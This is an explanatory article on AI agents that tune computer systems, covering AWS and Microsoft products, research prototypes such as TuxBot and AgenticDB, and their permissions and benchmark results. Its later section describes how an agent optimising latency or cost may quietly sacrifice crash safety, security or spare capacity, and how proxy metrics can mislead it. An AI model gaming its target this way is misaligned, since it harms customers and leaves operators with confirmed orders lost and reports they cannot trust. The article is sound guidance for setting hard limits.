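# AI agents that tune performance across cloud and on-premises systems: how they work, what they gain and how to control them

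## What a performance-tuning agent is

A performance-tuning agent, or tuning agent for short, is software that uses an AI model to observe a running computer system, choose changes that should make it faster or cheaper, and either propose those changes to a person or apply them. Administrators and database specialists have always done this work by hand, and simpler programs have done parts of it for about two decades. Unlike those programs, a tuning agent can observe machines from several cloud providers together with machines that an organisation owns, and it can consider more than one kind of remedy. The products on sale investigate much more widely than they act, so it is useful to check what each one can read, recommend and change.

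An online shop might run its web servers on Amazon Web Services (AWS), its sales analytics on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and its customer database on-premises, meaning on hardware in its own data centre. These are all production systems, which are live systems that real customers or business processes depend on. The shop might tell its agent to keep p99 latency under 200 milliseconds at the lowest cost. p99 latency is the response time that 99% of requests do not exceed, so this target allows about 10 slow requests in every 1,000. Engineers call a stated target like this a service-level objective.

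One Friday evening, the shop's p99 latency climbs to 260 ms. Its autoscaler, a program that adds or removes capacity based on a fixed rule or a load forecast, adds web servers when their processors get busy. The processors aren't busy, so it adds none. The agent checks the telemetry (the measurements, logs and traces that systems emit about their own behaviour) and finds that the web servers are waiting for the database, where the slow requests spend most of their time. A new report sorts more rows than fit in the memory the database allows for a sort, so the database writes the overflow to disk. This memory limit is a knob, one of hundreds of adjustable settings. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, it is called work_mem and defaults to 4 megabytes.

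Raising the allowance to 64 megabytes would probably fix the slow report, but it could also take the shop down. The allowance applies to each sort on each connection, so 400 connections sorting at once could claim about 25 gigabytes, and a server without that much to spare may crash. The scope of damage, meaning how many systems or users a bad change can reach before something stops it, would include every customer. The shop would therefore want to try the change first on a canary, a small share of servers or traffic that receives a change early so that harm shows before the change spreads. One of several read-only copies of the database would work as the canary. The shop would also want a rollback ready, meaning a return to the previous configuration. It also has to choose between review mode, in which a person must approve the agent's proposed change before it runs, and autonomous mode,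 in which the agent applies the change without asking and reports it afterwards.

### What an agent can change

The smallest changes an agent can make are to knobs, which are individual settings. An operating system has a scheduler time slice, which sets how long one program can use the processor before another gets a turn, and memory limits for each program. A database adds settings for caching, connections and sorting. Some changes take effect immediately, while others, such as a change to PostgreSQL's main cache size, need a restart, which interrupts a production system.

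An agent can also adjust capacity by using bigger servers or more of them, which directly affects the bill. Most automatic tuning today is of this kind, because cloud providers let software rent and return machines within minutes.

An agent may also change where work runs. Suppose each query from the shop's web servers to its data centre spends 5 ms in transit, and a page makes 20 queries one after another. Transit alone takes 100 ms, half of the 200 ms, and changing memory settings won't reduce it. Moving the web servers nearer to the database or keeping a copy of the data beside them would, but either is a migration with its own risks and costs.

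### From autonomic computing to language models

*The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, published in 2003 by Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM, is a well-known starting point for the idea of handing all this to software. It argued that computer systems were becoming too complex for even skilled people to configure and tune. It proposed systems that manage themselves according to goals from administrators, much as the autonomic nervous system controls the heartbeat without conscious attention. Self-optimisation was one of the four abilities it said such systems should have. The shop's instruction fits this proposal closely because it sets a goal without specifying a method.

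What the industry adopted first was humbler. Rule-based autoscalers watch one or two numbers and move one lever. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, uses this rule in its standard autoscaler:

desired copies = current copies × (current load ÷ target load), rounded up

If a service has 10 copies running at 80% processor load and the target is 50%, the rule gives 16 copies. Anyone can calculate this in advance, which is a large part of why operators trust the rule. But it doesn't help on the shop's Friday evening, because the web servers' load is normal.

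Statistical tuners automate the choice of configuration settings. OtterTune, which Dana Van Aken, Andrew Pavlo and colleagues described in 2017, ran a database under one configuration, measured the result, and fitted a statistical model that estimated how untried settings would perform and how uncertain each estimate was. It then chose the next settings to try, balancing promising ones against unexplored ones, and repeated the process. Such a tuner can find combinations that no expert would guess. But it uses only numerical data, so it can't take into account a manual's warning that a setting applies per connection, or the fact that someone deployed a new report that morning.

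Language models allowed tuning systems to use written information. Immanuel Trummer's DB-BERT (2022) extracted hints about settings from database manuals and then tested them on the database. In later agents, the model could use tools to query logs, read source code and run commands, and it chose what to look at next based on each result.

A case on AWS's product page for its DevOps Agent shows what that adds. Zenchef, a restaurant-software company, had a failing connection to a partner, and its monitoring showed nothing significant. The agent ruled out authentication, checked recent deployments, and traced the fault to a new version of the code that could not handle one unfamiliar value in the database. The vendor chose this success to publish, but neither a scaling rule nor a statistical tuner could have found the fault, because the evidence was in the code. The agent can also propose a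 wider range of remedies. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes network examples in which the same agent reads firewall logs, routing tables and the record of recent configuration changes, matches the disruption to the change that caused it, and presents a fix for review.

A language model is less predictable than a fixed scaling rule. The rule always turns ten copies at 80% load into sixteen, whereas the model may investigate the same alarm differently from one day to the next. It can also fail in new ways. An entry of 27 May 2026 in *What's new*, AWS's change log for the DevOps Agent, records that the agent now detects when it is repeating an identical call and breaks out of the loop. A day later AWS added a dedicated tool for calculating timestamps, so that the agent's log queries cover the hours the user asked for. An agent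 that reads the wrong hour's logs can reason soundly and still identify the wrong cause. Since June the agent has also kept memories of past investigations, so its handling of an alarm can change over the months without anyone installing a new version.

### What is on sale at the end of 2026

Vendors sell these agents mainly as help for engineers who answer alarms at night, with performance tuning as a side benefit. AWS (2026) made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March, adding support for investigating applications in Azure and on-premises, and says that the product "optimizes application reliability and performance" across all these environments. The features AWS describes involve less tuning than that suggests. According to its overview, the agent starts investigating when an alert arrives, then writes a plan with actions to resolve the incident, check that they worked and revert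 them if necessary. It also recommends improvements, including infrastructure optimisation, based on patterns in past incidents. The closest feature to tuning on the product page is a custom agent that customers can schedule to report daily on slow queries and parameter tuning, but somebody else has to make the changes. Customers quoted on the page report shorter investigations, but not lower latency or smaller bills.

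Reading data is the agent's broadest capability. On AWS, it reads resource configurations, metrics and logs. For Azure, the customer grants it read access to a subscription, according to AWS's *Connecting Azure Resources*. It gets data on on-premises systems largely through monitoring tools and private network connections. T-Mobile, which is piloting the agent, collects logs from several clouds and its own data centres in an on-premises Splunk system, where the agent analyses them.

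The agent's ability to make changes was added late, and so far it is documented only for AWS. AWS had earlier told customers to grant the agent only read permissions and to avoid any that would let it modify or delete resources. According to the change log, AWS added "directed actions" on 25 August 2026. These are operations that a user explicitly asks the agent to perform, and those that create or modify resources are off by default. The entry refers to connected services as well as AWS accounts, but it describes only AWS permissions.

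An engineer's trial three days later shows the limits on what the agent can change. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, broke a demonstration system in two ways and asked the agent to repair it. In one case, the agent proposed restoring a deleted firewall rule but could not, because AWS's list of supported actions did not include that one, even though the account's permissions allowed it. In the other, it asked for approval and added a missing network route, and the application recovered. A person must approve every write operation. Some operations are blocked even with approval, including two that affect tuning. The agent will not delete resources, so it can't remove a surplus server by deleting it. It also will not pass an access role to a service, so it can't launch a server that carries one. A buyer who wants the agent to resize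 or add machines should first check that AWS's list includes those exact actions.

The change log also records connections with write access to GitHub, the code-hosting service. If an organisation keeps its server configuration in a repository and a pipeline applies any changes made there, an agent that can edit the repository could in principle use it to alter systems on any platform. A list of what an agent can change should therefore include that access.

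AWS announced a successor, AWS Ops Agent, at its re:Invent conference in December. MarketBeat (2026), in a machine-generated summary of the keynote, describes it as the next evolution of the DevOps Agent. According to the summary, the new agent is generally available and can review changes before production and help investigate and resolve issues, while its networking and financial operations features are in preview. The financial features are relevant to tuning because cost is half of the shop's instruction. The summary does not cover what the agent may read, recommend or change on each platform, so a buyer should get that from AWS in writing and not assume a broader reach than the DevOps Agent has.

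Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live services fast and available. It became generally available in March 2026, according to *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release* (dchelupati, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog. On Azure, it comes closer to tuning than AWS's product does. Microsoft's documentation lists processor profiling, memory analysis, latency assessment, read commands for any Azure service and, with approval, write commands to update or scale resources. Scaling resources is a form of capacity tuning. The roles that the customer grants determine which resources the agent can read or change. Microsoft suggests read access across a whole subscription if wanted, but write access only for specific groups of resources.

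In November, Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent now natively supports AWS and Google Cloud* (2026) announced built-in connections to both clouds, in public preview. Before that, customers could connect the agent to AWS through a proxy they configured themselves, which Microsoft says let it call AWS's own DevOps Agent. The new AWS connection uses tools from a server that AWS runs on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside software. The Google Cloud connection uses Google's command-line program and starts with read access. A customer can switch it to write access, but the agent still has only the permissions that Google Cloud's access controls give it.

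The choice of tools and approvals applies to all AWS connections together, but each account has its own access role. A company that wants the agent to make changes in a test account but only read in production has to set those permissions in the accounts' roles.

| Agent and platform | Reads | Recommends | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevOps Agent on AWS | Configuration, metrics, logs | Repair plans and improvements | Supported actions only, each with approval; off by default |
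| DevOps Agent on Azure | A connected subscription | Repair plans and improvements | No built-in route in AWS's setup guide |
| DevOps Agent on-premises | Monitoring tools, private connections | Repair plans and improvements | No built-in route in AWS's overview |
| SRE Agent on Azure | Any Azure service | Findings and fixes | Updates and scaling, with approval |
| SRE Agent on AWS (preview) | What the account's role allows | Findings across clouds | Depends on the role and the approval settings |
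| SRE Agent on Google Cloud (preview) | Default setting | Findings across clouds | Optional write setting, within Google's permissions |

Microsoft's November announcement covers the two rival clouds but not on-premises machines, and the shop's trouble on Friday evening was in its own data centre. If the database's logs reach a monitoring tool that the DevOps Agent can query, the agent might well find the cause and recommend the right memory setting. Someone at the shop would still have to apply the setting, unless the shop had built and connected its own tool to do it.

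## How an agent tunes a running system, step by step

A tuning agent picks a set of settings, applies them, measures the result, and uses that result to pick the next set. The commercial agents described above mostly investigate and leave people to apply the changes, so the clearest accounts of the whole loop come from research prototypes. *TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. It describes a program of the same name that uses language models to change Linux settings on a live server every few seconds.

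### The problem to solve

A request for the lowest bill with p99 latency under 200 ms is a constrained minimisation problem:

choose x from X to minimise f(x, w), subject to g(x, w) ≤ c

Here x is a list of settings, with one value for each knob, and X is the set of lists the system will accept. The workload, w, is the mix and rate of requests. The function f gives the cost, which can be whatever the operator wants to keep low, and g gives any quantity that has a limit, c. For the online shop, f is the hourly bill, g is p99 latency and c is 200 ms. In *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the database version as maximising a performance measure, such as throughput, instead of minimising cost, and include the database's internal measurements alongside the workload.

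Nobody can write down f for a real system, so the only way to learn its value at some x is to run the system with those settings and measure. The measurement is noisy because the workload keeps shifting. Eight knobs with ten values each give 100 million combinations, which would take almost 16 years to try at five seconds each, and Linux has more than 1,200 knobs. A bad trial on a test server wastes a few seconds, but on a production server it also gives real users slow replies, so the settings tried during the search matter as well as the final ones.

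### Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning

Bayesian optimisation is the method that OtterTune used. After every trial, the tuner refits a statistical model of f, which gives a predicted cost μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for any untried x. A scoring rule combines the two numbers, and the tuner tries the x with the highest score. One common rule is expected improvement. It is the average amount by which x should beat f*, the lowest cost measured so far, if every result worse than f* counts as zero:

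EI(x) = E[max(f* − f(x), 0)] = (f* − μ(x)) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), where z = (f* − μ(x)) / σ(x)

The right-hand form assumes that the model's predictions are normally distributed. Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the shop is minimising p99 latency and the best result so far is 200 ms. The model predicts 195 ms for configuration A, with an uncertainty of 5 ms, and 210 ms for configuration B, with an uncertainty of 40 ms. The formula gives A an expected improvement of 5.4 ms and B one of 11.5 ms, so the tuner tries B. This is sensible on a test server, because B might be very good. But the model also gives B a 60% chance of being worse than 200 ms and a 16% chance of exceeding 250 ms. The formula counts any result worse than 200 ms as zero improvement, whether it is 201 ms or 20 seconds. Some variants also weigh the estimated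 chance that a configuration will break a constraint, but that estimate comes from the same model, which has little data on untried settings.

Reinforcement learning treats tuning as a series of moves. At step t the system is in a state s_t, which includes its current settings and measurements. The tuner takes an action a_t, which changes one or more settings, and receives a reward R, such as the resulting fall in latency. It gradually improves its policy π, the rule that picks an action for each state, so as to

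maximise E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})] over policies π

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Because the sum covers many steps, the tuner can learn to accept a temporary slowdown that leads to better performance later. Expected improvement can't account for this trade-off.

Reinforcement learning needs a great deal of experience. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a table that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Eight knobs with only five levels each have 390,625 configurations, but a tuning session may have time for only 30 trials. *L2T-Tune* (2025), a paper on another database tuner, lists long offline training among the drawbacks of reinforcement learning and notes that existing tuning models typically need substantial retraining when the hardware or workload changes.

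### Legal settings that ruin a service

Both methods use only a knob's range of values, not its meaning. Liargkovas and colleagues show a possible consequence using MLOS, an open-source tuning framework from Microsoft, with expected improvement as its scoring rule. They used it to tune eight Linux knobs to minimise p99 latency for Memcached at a load of 500,000 requests per second. Memcached keeps frequently used data in memory so that applications can fetch it quickly.

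| Time | p99 latency | Requests per second | What MLOS had set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1.43 ms | 499,995 | A sound configuration |
| 20 s | 64.18 ms | 458,990 | Extreme busy polling, shallow idle states |
| 25 s | 68.38 ms | 466,478 | Heavy busy polling, 50 ms time slice |
| 150 s | 1.78 ms | 499,390 | A sound configuration again |
| 225 s | 15.02 ms | 498,136 | Minimum processor speed 70%, maximum 10% |
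| 250 s | 54.44 ms | 425,471 | Minimum 63%, maximum 3%, heavy busy polling |

Busy polling makes a processor repeatedly check the network card for new data instead of waiting for a signal from the card. A shallow idle state lets a processor wake quickly but saves little power. Each of these values was within its legal range and has its uses. For example, a 50 ms time slice might suit long calculations. But on a server that normally answers 99% of requests in under 1.5 ms, a program that waits behind a 50 ms slice responds far too late. The experiment doesn't separate the settings' effects, but together they made p99 latency more than 47 times worse.

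At 225 seconds, MLOS chose contradictory settings, with the processor's minimum speed above its maximum. Throughput stayed within 0.4% of its target, but p99 latency was ten times normal, so an operator watching only throughput would have missed the problem. Twenty-five seconds later, MLOS again set the minimum above the maximum, using different values.

An engineer could rule out that contradiction with a one-line constraint, and a careful user of MLOS probably would. Liargkovas and colleagues argue that such interactions are too numerous to list by hand and that bad combinations depend on the hardware and the workload. Their argument is persuasive for polling and time slices but weaker for a minimum and a maximum. Their PostgreSQL test supports the broader concern about interactions between knobs, since p99 latency under MLOS got 50% worse as they raised the number of knobs it could change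 from 1 to 32.

### One cycle of TuxBot

TuxBot uses a language model where MLOS uses a statistical model. The language model, trained on manuals, source code and engineers' discussions, is meant to rule out senseless combinations of settings without trying them on live traffic.

A session starts with a request that names the program to tune, the goal, the limits, and the knobs that TuxBot may change. In the paper's example, the goal is to minimise p99 latency (f in the notation above) while keeping processor power (g) under 60 watts (c).

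TuxBot then collects telemetry over a short window, five seconds in the tests. It records the application's latency or throughput if the application reports them, along with processor load, hardware counters, power draw, and the time processors spend in each idle state. It can work without the application's own figures, but with some loss of performance.

Next, TuxBot assembles the telemetry into a prompt. The goal, the limits, and each knob's type, range and description stay the same for the whole session. The current settings, the latest measurements and a short history of what TuxBot tried change with every window. In the example prompt, p99 latency is 12.21 ms and power draw is 58 watts. The history shows 15.11 ms with a deeper idle state called C2 and 11.37 ms with the shallower C1. A model can connect those results with the knob's description, since processors take longer to wake from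 deeper idle states. Shallow idle states contributed to the trouble with Memcached but help here, so a list of forbidden values would not have been much use.

Two language models share the decisions. A fast, cheap one (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the tests) proposes small changes every one to five seconds. A slower one (Gemini 2.5 Flash) runs every few tens of seconds, reviews a longer history and revises the strategy. With eight knobs, the fast model took 1.2 seconds to respond and the slower one took 9.7, but the fast model kept working while the slower one ran. When the slower model's answer arrives, TuxBot drops the fast model's older entries from the history and keeps the slower model's, so the fast model's prompt stays short but still includes the current strategy.

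Splitting the work this way mainly saves money. On the 11 workloads where no tuner failed catastrophically, the slower model alone did about as well as the pair but cost $0.42 a session, compared with $0.20 for the pair. The fast model alone cost $0.12 but improved on the default settings by only 25.4%, compared with 87.2% for the pair.

TuxBot can also draw on earlier sessions. After the first window, it looks up the three past runs with the most similar telemetry, and the slower model condenses them into a few lines of advice. Liargkovas and colleagues tested this on three workloads that were not in its memory. Advice from three runs raised the average gain from 144.7% to 202.9%, and results varied less between runs. Past runs can also mislead the agent. With advice from only the closest run, it did worse than with no memory, because the advice steered its search towards weaker settings.

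The models have no direct access to the operating system, so ordinary code first checks the proposal against the list of permitted knobs and values. TuxBot then writes the accepted values to Linux. If a write fails, the previous configuration stays in place. TuxBot measures the next window, adds the result to the history and starts again. When the session ends, it restores the original settings, so anyone who wants to keep the improved settings has to save them.

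TuxBot runs in autonomous mode and makes a decision every few seconds, too often for a person to approve each change. The operator controls it by setting the goal, the limits and the list of knobs beforehand.

### How well TuxBot did

Liargkovas and colleagues tested TuxBot on 13 workloads, including databases, search, speech recognition and data processing. They ran each tuner five times on each workload. Each run had 30 windows for tuning, followed by a stable phase of 20 more. In the stable phase, the workloads performed 72.5% better on average with TuxBot than with Linux's default settings. For latency, that means the default figure is 1.725 times the tuned one, so tuning cuts latency by 42%. The model calls cost about $0.20 per session, so one session a day on each of 1,000 servers would cost about $200 a day.

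The abstract also reports that TuxBot did 153.3% better than MLOS, a figure that comes from dividing TuxBot's 1.725 by MLOS's 0.681. The gap is large partly because MLOS finished 31.9% below the default settings, so an operator who changed nothing would also have beaten it.

Much of MLOS's poor average comes from Memcached and from Xapian, a search engine. On Xapian, MLOS tried settings that caused an overload, which continued even after it changed them. In the stable phase, p99 latency averaged about 80 seconds, compared with 49 ms under the default settings. Avoiding such an overload is a real advantage, and possibly the most important one in production, but it is weak evidence of how much faster an ordinary workload will run. Without those two workloads, TuxBot gained 87.2% and MLOS 50.5%, which makes TuxBot about 24% better than MLOS.

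Two other workloads, the in-memory databases Masstree and Silo, have the opposite effect. TuxBot cut their p99 latency roughly twentyfold, from about 23 ms to just over 1 ms. Liargkovas and colleagues write that the gains are broad, and nine of the 13 workloads did improve by more than 5%, but the average depends heavily on these two. The median workload gained 10.1%. The last row below is calculated from each workload's published results.

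| Workloads in the average | TuxBot against defaults | MLOS against defaults |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | +72.5% | −31.9% |
| 11, without Xapian and Memcached | +87.2% | +50.5% |
| 9, also without Masstree and Silo | about +10% | about 0% |

An operator with a fairly ordinary database or web service should probably expect a gain of about 10%, with a small chance of finding a default setting that is badly wrong for the workload.

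The stable phase also favours TuxBot because TuxBot had stopped changing settings by then, while MLOS kept exploring and its bad trials still counted against it. A fairer test would have fixed MLOS at the best configuration it had found. The first 30 windows are a better comparison because both tuners were still searching. In those windows, TuxBot gained 73.2% on the 11 workloads and MLOS gained 35.6%, so TuxBot's lead doesn't depend on the stable phase.

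TuxBot also degraded performance less often while it searched. In the median run, performance was worse than under the default settings in 16.9% of its tuning windows, compared with 28.8% for MLOS. Some workloads still slowed down. Memcached's p99 latency was about 15% worse than the default during tuning before returning to normal, and throughput on Sphinx, a speech recogniser, fell by 11%.

An older method sometimes performed best. On a PostgreSQL workload modelled on Wikipedia, a simple Bayesian optimiser cut p99 latency from 41.7 ms to 18.7 ms, while TuxBot cut it only to 37.5 ms. A search that avoids unusual configurations can miss one that works.

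The paper describes TuxBot as tuning up to 41 Linux knobs, but the main results come from the default set of eight. Only a smaller test on three workloads used 41. In that test, TuxBot's gain fell from 216.7% with eight knobs to 155.9% with 41. MLOS lost a larger share of its gain, which fell from 76.3% to 13.0%. Liargkovas and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which TuxBot narrows the knobs' ranges for ten windows and then hands over to MLOS. With 41 knobs, the hybrid had the best final result of the three, at 203.9%, although its gains during tuning were about half of TuxBot's.

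The agent's results also depend on its language model. On the same three workloads, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the newer Gemini 3 Flash reduced the gain from 216.7% to 152.7%, raised the cost of a session to $0.28, and made the results less consistent. Operators should therefore retest a tuning agent after changing its model.

All of these tests were short and simple. Thirty windows of five seconds make two and a half minutes of measurement, and the stable phase adds 100 seconds. Liargkovas and colleagues report that longer tuning made no difference, but a benchmark with steady demand lacks the peaks that a production service can see over a week. Every run used one benchmark on one server, and all the servers were the same model. Production servers often run several programs that compete for the same processors, and a setting that helps one may slow another. TuxBot handles one main application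 per session, and its developers recommend it for long-running services with sustained demand. It is less suitable for short jobs, rapidly changing loads, or overloads that need a response within a second.

### Databases and kernel build options

A loop that acts every few seconds is too fast for settings that need a restart. *AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2027, released in June 2026 ahead of its journal date) extends the method to these settings. Its agent tunes MySQL and PostgreSQL. Each round includes a restart, if one is needed, and then a benchmark, which takes 60 seconds for most workloads.

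AgenticDB's language model first reads the database's own counters to diagnose the problem, choosing among causes such as too little cache, slow log writes, blocked transactions, or sorts that overflow to disk. It then proposes changes aimed at that cause. When further database changes stop helping, it moves on to tuning the operating system. In a test with a read-only PostgreSQL workload, the counters showed almost no log writes and many disk reads, which suggested tuning caching and query planning rather than logging.

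The closest earlier system is AgentTune, published in 2025. It also uses language models, but it first selects a limited group of database knobs and narrows their ranges, then searches within them for a fixed number of trials. In Yang and colleagues' tests, AgentTune often made quick gains and then levelled off, reaching its best result on three of the eight workloads in under three minutes. On the read-only PostgreSQL workload, it scored 467.9, against 1,083.6 for AgenticDB. Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor's system, but they gave both agents the same language model, starting settings and time limit.

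Across the eight workloads, AgenticDB beat the best of four rival tuners by an average of 118.1%, with a range from 5.7% to 337.7%. For seven of the workloads, the score is throughput divided by p95 latency, the response time that 95% of requests do not exceed. This score counts the same improvement twice. If a fixed number of clients each wait for a reply before sending another request, throughput rises as average latency falls, so about 48% more throughput could raise the score by 118%. The smallest gain, 5.7%, was on TPC-H, a set of analytical queries, and measures only the reduction in running time.

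The largest gains are on workloads that only write data, where a database can run faster by protecting that data less. MySQL has a setting that controls whether it forces each completed transaction to disk immediately. Relaxing it makes writes much faster, but a crash can then lose the most recent transactions. Yang and colleagues list this setting among those AgenticDB may change when log writes are the bottleneck. They also describe a check that rejected a change to how transactions see one another's data, because it would have altered what the benchmark tests. They do not say whether they kept the crash-safety setting fixed for every tuner, so a buyer who sees a large gain on writes should ask about it first.

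Tuning the operating system next added 24.0% on MySQL's write-only workload, between 1.1% and 6.2% on four others, and nothing on the remaining three. A full tuning process cost $3.97 on average with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $0.26 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gave somewhat weaker results.

SysInsight, a system by Zhang and colleagues, draws on MySQL's source code because manuals often give little information about a knob beyond its legal range. GPTuner, an earlier tuner that reads manuals, found a range narrower than MySQL's own limits for only 20 of 44 knobs. SysInsight analyses the code to find which functions each knob affects. A language model then reads that code and suggests when to raise or lower the knob, and experiments turn the suggestions into numerical rules. One rule applies when MySQL spends more than 16% of its time in a function that looks for free space in its main cache, and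 it enlarges the cache by 16% to 50% of the machine's memory. The rule has a confidence of 0.87, meaning that performance improved in 87% of the past trials where the condition held and the tuner made that change.

During tuning, SysInsight measures which functions take up the most time and retrieves the rules for the knobs that affect them. In one case, it set the cache to about half of memory instead of the usually recommended 70% to 80% and got better performance. It reached its best configuration 7.11 times faster than GPTuner on average, and that configuration performed 19.9% better. On each of two transaction workloads, it proposed only one configuration worse than the default. Preparation for each version of MySQL took 45 hours of code analysis and another four hours of language model work, which cost only about $5.

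All of SysInsight's tests started from MySQL's default settings, which give the main cache only 128 megabytes. Zhang and colleagues expect smaller gains where administrators have already set sensible values, as they have for most important production databases.

Linux also has more than 18,000 options that take effect only when someone compiles its kernel, the core of the operating system. *TuneAgent* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning differently from Q-learning. It trains a language model beforehand, without using a live system, and the trained model then writes a complete kernel configuration. The training rewards a correct format, valid settings and better performance. Compiling and testing a kernel after every step would be too slow, so a second language model estimates the effect on performance. The agent therefore learned partly from estimates, and only the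 final tests used real measurements.

In those tests, the kernel configured by the larger version of TuneAgent scored 5.6% higher than the default kernel on UnixBench, a general benchmark. The improvement was up to 51.8% for the web server Nginx and about 9% for PostgreSQL, but under 4% for Redis, an in-memory database. TuneAgent's configurations compiled and started 93.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the same language model before training. About one kernel in 16 still failed to build or boot, a rate that is dangerous outside a build server.

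| System | What it changes | How a change takes effect | Main result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuxBot | Linux runtime knobs | Immediately, on a live server | 72.5% better | Linux defaults |
| AgenticDB | Database knobs, then Linux settings | Immediately or after a restart, then a benchmark | 118.1% better | Best rival tuner on each workload |
| SysInsight | MySQL knobs | Before each test run | 19.9% better, 7.11 times faster to find | GPTuner |
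| TuneAgent | Kernel build options | After compiling and rebooting | 5.6% better | Default kernel |

The percentages in the table aren't comparable across the four systems, because they measure different things against different baselines. Only TuxBot was designed to learn from a service while it runs. The online shop could use AgenticDB's approach, because AgenticDB's list of causes includes sorts that overflow to disk, which caused the slow Friday evening. But AgenticDB tests each change by running a benchmark, and a standard benchmark wouldn't include the shop's new report. The shop would need to test changes on a copy of its database, using a recording of that evening's queries, and then apply the resulting settings to the real database.

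## Choosing what to optimise and checking that it improved

A tuning agent may sacrifice anything left out of its target if that improves the metric it is optimising. The online shop asked for the lowest bill with p99 latency under 200 ms. It didn't mention keeping orders safe in a crash, encrypting traffic, or holding servers in reserve in case one fails. All of these add to the bill or the latency, so cutting them would bring the agent closer to its target. A language model may have learned in training that shops care about their orders, but the shop shouldn't depend on that.

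### A faster database that can lose orders

Like MySQL, PostgreSQL can trade crash safety for faster writes. Switching off its synchronous_commit setting lets it confirm a transaction and write it to disk shortly afterwards. According to begriffs open source's *Asynchronous Commit*, a copy of a page from the PostgreSQL 18 manual, waiting for the disk takes up much of a short transaction's time, so the change can raise throughput considerably. Curated SQL's *Asynchronous Commits in PostgreSQL* quotes Shayon Mukherjee, who saw 30% more transactions per second and a 20% drop in peak processor load on a write-heavy system. That is one person's report, but an agent that measured a similar gain would have good reason to keep the change.

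The cost appears only in a crash. PostgreSQL's *Write Ahead Log*, the manual's page on these settings, puts the maximum delay between confirmation and safe storage at three times another setting, wal_writer_delay. That setting defaults to 200 ms, and begriffs open source's *Write Ahead Log* gives the same default for version 18. For a shop that handles 2,000 transactions a second:

3 × 200 ms = 600 ms

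0.6 s × 2,000 transactions per second = 1,200 transactions

A crash could therefore erase up to 1,200 transactions that the shop had already confirmed to its customers. The database would restart in a consistent state, as if those transactions had never succeeded, and the latency chart would show the improvement but not the loss. The shop's payment provider might still have charged the customers.

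The 600 ms figure isn't a guaranteed maximum. In a message on The Mail Archive, a critic called the manual's wording "far too reassuring" because the operating system may not wake the process that writes to disk at the times it requested. An agent could also lengthen the delay by raising wal_writer_delay. At one second, the documented maximum would become three seconds, or 6,000 transactions. An agent could also lose confirmed orders if it restarted the database with an immediate-mode shutdown to apply another setting, because PostgreSQL treats that shutdown like a crash.

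PostgreSQL allows a different mode for each transaction, so the shop could still use the faster mode for page-view logs and keep the safe one for orders. Its developers should make that choice, since performance counters don't show which transactions matter to customers.

Several other PostgreSQL settings trade protection for speed in ways that a latency chart would miss:

| Change | What it speeds up | What it can cost |
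|---|---|---|
| Switch off fsync | Writes | Unrecoverable corruption after a power failure or system crash |
| Switch off full_page_writes | Normal operation | Unrecoverable or silent corruption after a system failure |
| Write checkpoints less often | Writes, by reducing the data logged | Longer recovery after a crash |
| Set wal_level to minimal | Some bulk operations | Earlier base backups no longer work for point-in-time recovery |

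### Metrics that stand in for latency

The shop can measure the response times its customers see, but some organisations can't, because an old or proprietary application doesn't report them. Their agents then have to use a measurement from the machine itself, such as instructions per cycle, the number of instructions a processor completes in each tick of its clock. A higher number doesn't always mean better performance, because a processor can complete many instructions while it repeatedly checks for work that hasn't arrived.

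Liargkovas and colleagues tested this with MLOS, the statistical tuner they compared with TuxBot, on PostgreSQL running a workload modelled on Wikipedia. When MLOS minimised p99 latency directly, it beat the default settings. Switching the target to either instructions per cycle or cache misses (requests for data that the processor's fast memory doesn't hold) made p99 latency about twice as high as when MLOS optimised it directly.

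A language model can read many system metrics together and judge from the pattern whether the application is doing better. With these system metrics alone, TuxBot improved performance by 31.9% over the defaults on the 13 workloads, compared with 72.5% when it could also see the application's own figures. The abstract puts its lead over an MLOS that did see those figures at 93.7 percentage points, but that number is a ratio, like the earlier 153.3%, and MLOS's failures on Xapian and Memcached inflate it in the same way. The other 11 give a more useful comparison:

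| What the tuner could see | TuxBot | MLOS |
|---|---|---|
| The application's own metrics | +87.2% | +50.5% |
| All system metrics | +64.0% | Not possible without a formula to combine them |
| Instructions per cycle only | +47.2% | −24.1% |

TuxBot without the application's metrics still did better than MLOS with them, which is good for anyone who runs software they can't modify. But the researchers knew this only because they measured the applications separately. An operator without such measurements wouldn't know whether the agent had improved performance by 64% or made it worse. Connecting a new application's metrics is therefore worthwhile for an important service. Liargkovas and colleagues say it takes under 30 minutes in most cases, though some programs need modification first.

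### One quantity to improve, and limits on the rest

A sound target has one quantity to improve and hard limits on everything the operator won't sacrifice to improve it. The numbers in the shop's target below are examples.

| Part of the target | The shop's version | When software can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to improve | Lowest hourly bill | After the change |
| Latency | p99 of successful requests under 200 ms | After the change |
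| Durability | Synchronous commit for orders; no change to fsync, full_page_writes or backups | Before the change |
| Security settings | No change to encryption, firewall rules or access roles | Before the change |
| Error rate | At most 0.1% of requests fail | After the change |
| Spending | At most $60 an hour, including the agent's model calls | Before, from the price list |
| Spare capacity | The servers can carry last week's peak with one of them down | Before, by calculation |

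Spare capacity needs its own minimum because an agent that minimises the bill will otherwise remove it. Suppose the shop runs four web servers at 70% load. If one fails, the other three rise to about 93% and the shop stays open. If the agent has saved money by packing work onto the servers until each runs at 90%, the same failure would require 120% from each remaining server, which is more than it can supply. Until a server fails, the second arrangement is cheaper and may well meet the latency target.

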